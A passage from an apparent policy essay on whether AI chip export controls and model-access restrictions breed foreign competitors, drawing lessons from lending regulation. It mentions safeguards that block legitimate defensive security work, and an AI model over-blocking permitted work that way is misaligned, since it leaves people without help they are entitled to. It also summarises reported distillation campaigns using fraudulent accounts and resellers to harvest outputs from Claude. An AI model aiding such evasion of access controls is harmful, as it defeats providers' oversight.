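So far, this section has assumed that the outside provider would exist even without the restrictions. Some critics argue that restrictions help create these companies, or at least make them better. If so, the displacement rate understates the damage, because people who never lost access to anything may use the new models too.

The usual example is American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. These restrict an input to AI rather than its use, but the argument is similar. In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

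There is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies learned to develop AI with less money and computing power. DeepSeek reported that the main training for R1 cost about $5.9 million, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and later analyses questioned it. In 2025, the Chinese model trained with the most computation, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 3% as much as the top American model, xAI's Grok 4, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Luong attributes China's technical advances partly to necessity.

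Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the strongest version of the claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. They argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap between the U.S. and China, and may have helped close it by pushing China to develop cheap, open and self-sufficient AI. They see the same pattern after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, when Zhipu, the city of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana all released models. Sakana advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

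The June order can't have led to these models, since GLM-5.2 came out within days of it and must have taken much longer to develop. The order did give the companies a good sales argument, which may help them earn more and train better models later. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model is based on Qwen, but price or quality could explain that choice as much as distrust of Washington.

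### What the chip-control evidence shows

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They counted how often GitHub developers copied repositories (collections of code) into their own accounts around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act and the first major chip controls in 2022, and tighter controls in 2023 and 2024. Copying of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American, a difference of about one copy per repository every eight weeks.

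The method for locating developers is crude. It counted anyone who copied a repository before 6pm, by GitHub's timestamp, as Chinese and anyone who did so later as American. If the timestamps were in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's normally are, the Chinese group would include Europeans at work and New Yorkers in the morning.

The choice of events is also a problem, because the CHIPS Act was mainly a domestic investment law and the first chip controls followed only eight weeks later, so responses to the two are hard to separate. The repositories also include American ones, so the extra copying shows more interest in open AI tools, but not that the controls led Chinese companies to release more models.

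The same study found that Chinese research on efficient AI grew after the 2022 controls. But its chart shows the difference between the number of Chinese and American contributions to such papers, without adjusting for total AI research. Chinese AI research was growing faster than American AI research overall, so the difference could have widened even if the share devoted to efficiency had stayed the same.

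Figures on China's own chip industry can mislead in a similar way. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. If China bought 30 domestic chips and 80 imported ones, and an export control cut imports to 30, the domestic share would rise from 27% to 50% even if Chinese companies made no more chips. The Chinese government has also encouraged the shift to domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when the US government allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government discouraged its AI companies from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get.

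Supporters of the controls have a good reply to the DeepSeek example. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first version of the rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes this choice to the weaker quality, supply and software of Chinese chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that DeepSeek succeeded partly because the government first applied the controls poorly, and that stricter ones could still work. Smuggling weakened the controls further. Gomes cites an American prosecution over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

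If DeepSeek succeeded partly because it could still get good American chips, its success is weak evidence that denying it chips backfired. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force, but none of these studies can show whether it would have narrowed faster without them. Even Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, which opposes a strategy based on denying access, accepts that export controls delay competitors and impose real costs.

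### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A chip shortage better explains why a company would train a model cheaply than why it would then give the model away. Luong calls it an open question whether China's openness is a preference or an adaptation to necessity.

Chinese companies had several commercial reasons to release their models openly. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that they probably did so to catch up with American rivals and gain users quickly, and not on government orders, because AI was a minor issue for the central government before DeepSeek's success. Webster notes that an open release can attract attention when a startup needs investors and staff, and that Alibaba may gain cloud business from people who use Qwen. Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so companies lose less revenue by giving a model away.

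*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, also mentions national prestige, state funding and a wish to undercut American companies' revenue. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) likewise describes the weights Alibaba and DeepSeek released in August 2026 as a challenge to closed competitors.

The timing also suggests that competition mattered. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Alibaba was developing Qwen long before DeepSeek became famous, while Baidu first kept its models closed and later published the weights of some of its leading ones. Both companies faced the same chip controls, so the controls alone can't explain why one opened its models before the other.

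Chip controls could still have encouraged openness indirectly. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let foreign hosts run the model. Moonshot's pause on subscriptions makes this plausible. But the company had announced before the pause that it would release Kimi K3's weights, so the shortage can't have been the reason for that release.

### Learning from the restricted model

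An AI company can improve its model by training it on the answers of a competitor's stronger model, which is called distillation. Lending has no equivalent, since a loan shark gains nothing from the existence of a licensed lender.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

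| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and image analysis |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

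Anthropic argues that people wrongly take these companies' rapid progress as proof that export controls fail, when much of that progress depends on American models. If this is right, a restriction that kept competitors out would slow outside providers rather than create rivals. But Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, and the companies still got access through resellers. A restriction that competitors can evade can therefore help them build the models that restricted users later move to.

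How much the three companies gained is unknown. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with all three. In its report, it counted the exchanges but did not measure how much they improved any company's model. DeepSeek, the company that critics of the controls mention most often, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

The argument that restrictions create competitors is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest, especially when a service is cut off only briefly. The more plausible risk is that a long restriction gives outside providers time to grow gradually into competitors, using the revenue and experience they gain from each customer who moves.

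### What lending suggests for AI rules

One lesson from lending that AI rules can copy is to cover close substitutes together. Kenya's cap left out the largest phone lender, which then gained the riskiest borrowers, while Illinois wrote its cap to include anyone who lends to a resident. An AI rule can cover substitutes by naming a capability or type of service instead of a company, as New York's law on companion chatbots does. The June order applied to only two Anthropic models, although other companies' models could do the tasks that had caused the concern.

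This works best for hosted services within one country. It can't cover weights that people have already downloaded, and a partial ban on future releases could make matters worse. Just Security warns that stopping American companies from publishing weights would send the world's developers to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, COCOM. A similar agreement on open weights would need to include China, which publishes many of the most capable open models.

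Broader coverage also has a drawback. In the Kenyan study's model, extending the cap to the exempt lender left risky borrowers with no loans. An AI rule that covered every provider would similarly shut out legitimate users unless it also gave them a legal way to do their work.

The easiest lesson to apply from lending is probably to keep a legitimate route open. The Uniform Small Loan Law let licensed lenders charge enough to stay in business, although historians disagree about how many customers they took from loan sharks. The AI equivalent is a check that legitimate users can pass easily. For example, a provider could approve a security team in advance so that its filters don't block the team during an attack. Governments could also subsidise monitored cloud access, as Gomes proposes, for users who can't afford the commercial services.

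After its own break-in, Hugging Face still supports safeguards on hosted models, but advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. That is sensible for a company with the hardware, but a small firm may have to rely on a provider's approval process. Commey lists two figures that would show how well such a process works: how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception. Nobody has measured either, but AI companies could start now.

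The remaining lesson is to act against suppliers more than users. Closing online lenders' bank accounts sharply cut illegal borrowing without anyone finding and punishing the borrowers. AI rules could target resellers and foreign APIs in the same way, by requiring checks from the payment companies and cloud platforms they depend on. Banning individual accounts is much less effective. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

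Singapore's crackdown reduced lending but left borrowers with higher rates and more harassment. Pressure on AI resellers might also hurt customers, by driving out the more honest resellers first and leaving those that secretly substitute cheaper models.

Gomes suggests going further up the supply chain, with chips that can verify what they are running and limit large unverified jobs. This would make it harder to run a big model in secret, but it would not affect chips people already own and would raise concerns about surveillance.

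With open models, a regulator has to act before publication, for example by requiring tests or a delayed release.
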